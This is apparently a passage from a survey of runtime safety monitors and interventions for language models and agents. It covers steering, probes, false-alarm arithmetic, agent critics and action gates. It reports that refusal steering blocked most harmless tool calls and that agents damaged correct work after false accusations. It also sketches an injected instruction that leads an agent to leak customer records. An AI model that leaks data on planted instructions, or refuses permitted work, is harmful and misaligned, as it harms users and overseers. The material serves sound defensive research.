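*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations as the model replies and estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe examples in a calibration set. On 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 64% of cases. It slowed generation by about 2%, compared with 79% for a separate guard model that checked each new token.

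Nearly 90% of those alarms came within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may mostly have detected harmful requests rather than replies that were becoming harmful. The count also includes any replies that would have been refusals. When the monitor had to distinguish safe from unsafe replies, its AUROC was 0.71 on general dialogue and 0.86 on advice. *AERIC* does not specify what a system should do after an alarm.

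### Changing the first few words

*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of timing for a safety intervention. The researchers built a steering vector from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same requests, then added it at a single token near the start of the reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, adding the vector at the third token raised the share of harmful requests that got both safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29% to 82%.

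They then applied the same edit, at the same strength, to other positions. Separately, they trained probes to predict from the activations whether an unedited response would be unsafe.

| Token of the reasoning | Gain in safe responses, in percentage points | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 55 | Not reported |
| Third | 49 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 45 | Not reported |
| Fifth | 27 | 0.75 |
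| Seventh to ninth | 8–12 | Not reported |

The probe predicted the outcome at least as accurately at the fifth token as at the third, but the edit had lost almost half of its effect by then, so the probe's accuracy did not show where the edit would work best. The small rise in AUROC between the two tokens could be due to chance, since it was measured on 272 examples and did not appear on a second set of requests.

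The edit worked almost entirely by changing the next word. The model usually began "Okay, so I", and in 94% of comparisons the edit changed "I" to "the". Replacing that word without editing the activations gave a gain of 50 points, compared with 51 for the full edit. Editing the activations but forcing the model to keep the original word gave no gain. The word is therefore a forking token in the strict sense, although neither "I" nor "the" has any obvious connection to safety.

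When Zhang and colleagues made the reasoning start with a neutral phrase such as "First,", the most effective position moved to the fourth token after the phrase. The best position therefore depended on the model's place in its opening sentence, not on a fixed token number. But they tested only the first few words, so their results don't show whether the same edit could stop a model that turned toward compliance hundreds of tokens later. They also took the vector from the third token, which may have favoured nearby positions. The gains were much smaller in Qwen3-8B, which already gave safe responses about 80% of the time.

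It also helped to edit only some requests. Editing every request raised the refusal rate on harmless ones from 5.3% to 10.7%. When a simple classifier decided whether to edit, the rate was 5.4%, and the gain on harmful requests was essentially unchanged. The classifier chose only which requests to edit, and the position of the edit within each response was fixed.

An overseer can also wait to intervene until the reasoning looks unsafe. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, scored each reasoning step with a separate safety model and inserted "Wait, think safely" when the score fell too low. For one model that reads both images and text, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63% to 6%. Phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", worked poorly.

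To study timing, Ghosal and colleagues allowed corrections only in the first few steps and varied the number of steps. Allowing them in the first one to three steps gave most of the benefit. This shows that early correction can be enough, but not that a later start would fail, because every version could act from the first step. Versions with more permitted steps could also apply more correction in total.

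*CARE* (2025) comes closer to comparing timed and continuous intervention. Its full method checks the text repeatedly, rewinds when it finds a risk, and intervenes there. A simpler version rewinds once and then intervenes for the rest of the response. At the highest strength, the simpler version produced fewer harmful responses (3.5% against 4.6%) and caused much less delay, but its text quality was up to 8.5% lower.

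### Harmless requests that look harmful

A detector can look excellent because the harmless examples in its test are easy to tell from harmful ones. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (*What Intermediate Layers Know*, 2026) tried to recognise harmful prompts from changes in entropy. They took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, converted them directly into next-token probabilities, and computed the entropy at each token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, they scored each prompt by the share of steps at which entropy fell.

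This score separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.941. The researchers then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, and the AUROC fell to 0.348, which is worse than guessing. The harmless prompt scored as more dangerous than the harmful one in about 65% of pairs, rising to 91% for one of the three harmful sets. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same drop, from 0.941 to 0.347.

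Kendall's τ, the trend measure that ecologists use, also failed, falling from 0.798 to 0.351 on Llama. The scores evidently depended more on how the prompts were written than on what was requested. Nikolenko and colleagues reply that most everyday requests don't resemble attacks, so the drop doesn't predict the false-alarm rate in normal use. That is fair, but nurses, security researchers and crime novelists often ask questions that do look dangerous, and a monitor tested only on everyday requests may wrongly flag them.

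The detector read the prompt rather than the reply, so this is not direct evidence about warnings during reasoning. *TERM* (2026) adjusts steering while the model writes, using a different measure, the entropy of the model's attention. This signal also fluctuates on harmless prompts and can trigger some steering.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1% of runs go wrong. A monitor catches 80% of these and also raises an alarm on 10% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs:

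- 100 go wrong, and the monitor catches 80 of them.
- 9,900 go well, and the monitor raises an alarm on 990 of them.
- Of the 1,070 alarms, 80 are right, which is about 7%.

If 30% of runs went wrong, as they might on a benchmark full of attacks, 77% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Testing on such a benchmark would therefore hide how many alarms are false when few runs go wrong. Ecologists miss false alarms in a similar way when they choose records from lakes because those lakes collapsed. For half of the alarms to be right when only 1% of runs go wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

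A low false-alarm rate per check can also add up over a run. If a monitor checks an agent after each of 50 steps, and each check has an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt almost 10% of good runs.

### When is it worth intervening?

A monitor that is usually wrong can still be worth using if the harm is serious and a needless intervention is cheap. Let p be the share of runs that go wrong, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of good runs that it interrupts. Let B be the benefit of preventing one harm and C the cost of one needless intervention. Some catches come too late or the intervention fails, so let q be the share of catches that actually prevent the harm. The average value per run is

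p·s·q·B − (1 − p)·f·C

which is positive when

B/C > (1 − p)·f / (p·s·q)

With the numbers above and q = 1, preventing a harm has to be worth more than about 12 needless interventions. If only half of the catches prevent the harm, it has to be worth more than about 25.

Lead time enters through q. If an intervention needs 20 tokens to take effect, q can't exceed the share of catches that come at least 20 tokens before the harm. Waiting usually makes the monitor more accurate but leaves less time. An invented comparison shows the trade-off:

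| | Early alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 80% | 90% |
| Good runs interrupted | 10% | 2% |
| Catches that prevent the harm | 90% | 30% |
| Value over 10,000 runs if B = 10C | −270C | +72C |
| Value over 10,000 runs if B = 50C | +2,610C | +1,152C |

The late alarm is better for minor harms, and the early one is better once B exceeds about 18C. Intervening in every run would prevent 90 harms instead of the early alarm's 72, but it would also mean 9,900 needless interventions instead of 990, so it is better than the early alarm only if B exceeds about 495C. When the harm is severe enough and the intervention mild enough, intervening in every run is therefore better than timing the intervention, even with a fairly good detector.

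Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a simpler rule for the case where rescuing a run is worth as much as ruining one costs. If r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, it helps when

p > d/(r + d)

In a pilot with an agent doing simulated household tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and ruined about 56% of successful ones (d), so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best intervention raised success by 2.8 percentage points. If only 1% of runs went wrong, a method that rescued 12% of them would help only if it ruined fewer than about 0.12% of the good ones.

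Statistical guarantees don't remove the need for this calculation. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives rules that limit false interventions, but its guarantees don't cover how an intervention affects the rest of the run. *RESCUE* (2026) measured that effect for robots. In its two main tests, where the robots' control programs were strong, no real monitor was shown to do better than never intervening, even with a threshold chosen to give the best result.

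### Interrupting an agent

The same study by Vasudev and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that prediction isn't enough. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic raised an alarm, the program undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 100 trivia questions that require searching for documents.

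| When the program intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic gave failure a probability above 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic gave failure a probability above 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only in runs that would have failed, chosen with hindsight | 64.7% |

The critic did little better than random timing, and a two-point difference on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. Another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38% with the same kind of intervention. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was on course to succeed. Early interventions influence the outcome most, which can be harmful when the agent would have succeeded without them.

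Falsely accusing an agent of a mistake can also lead it to do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after such an accusation. Warning an agent because of a false alarm could have the same effect, so C may be much larger than it would be if a false alarm only caused a short delay.

Uniform steering is a risky alternative because it can also block harmless actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that steering agents toward refusal removed 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls in three models at the largest strength that still gave coherent text. Tool calls are the commands by which an agent searches, edits files or sends messages, so losing this many would make the agent nearly useless. Agents therefore need selective intervention, even though the evidence for any particular detector is weak.

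Warnings can come well before a run ends. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of agents' actions and the responses to them. With a threshold meant to interrupt 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The first alarm typically came with 15% to 39% of the run remaining. In one example, it came at step 13 of 20.

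But these were failures to complete a task. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs on a retail benchmark against five explicit rules and found that 21 broke at least one. A monitor trained only on whether runs succeeded would learn to treat those 21 as good. To prevent harm, an alarm must also come before the unsafe action, rather than just before the end of the run. An alarm at step 13 is useless if the agent deleted the files at step 9.

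### Actions that cannot be undone

An overseer can rewind text and restore files that have backups, but some actions, such as most payments, can't be undone. Vasudev and colleagues' method of undoing the last action depends on restoring the earlier state, which is much easier in a simulation.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures timing against the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. It also marks the step where the risk first becomes visible and the step that breaks the rules. Suppose an agent reads customer records along with a hidden instruction to leak them, copies them to a public folder, and then emails the link to an outsider. The risk becomes visible at the first step, the second step breaks the rules, and stopping the email may still prevent the harm.

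They trained a monitor with 4 billion parameters to choose before each action whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. Training rewarded asking while there was still time and stopping at the last preventable step. In tests on recorded runs, the first intervention on an unsafe run came:

- at the last preventable step in 30% of cases
- one step earlier in 29%
- two or more steps earlier in 20%
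- too late or not at all in 21%

The monitor would also have interrupted 20% of safe runs. If 1% of all runs were unsafe, only about 3% to 4% of the runs it interrupted would be unsafe. Because the test used recorded runs, it doesn't show what the agents would have done after being interrupted.

For actions that can't be undone, the simplest approach is to hold each proposed action until a check is complete. The overseer can read the proposal before it is carried out, so it doesn't need to predict the action many steps ahead. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced damage to correct work by about 72%. It depends on the kind of action, not on any sign that the model is about to commit to it, so it is the baseline that a warning signal has to beat. However, a check on the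 final action may come too late when harm builds up through actions that each look harmless.
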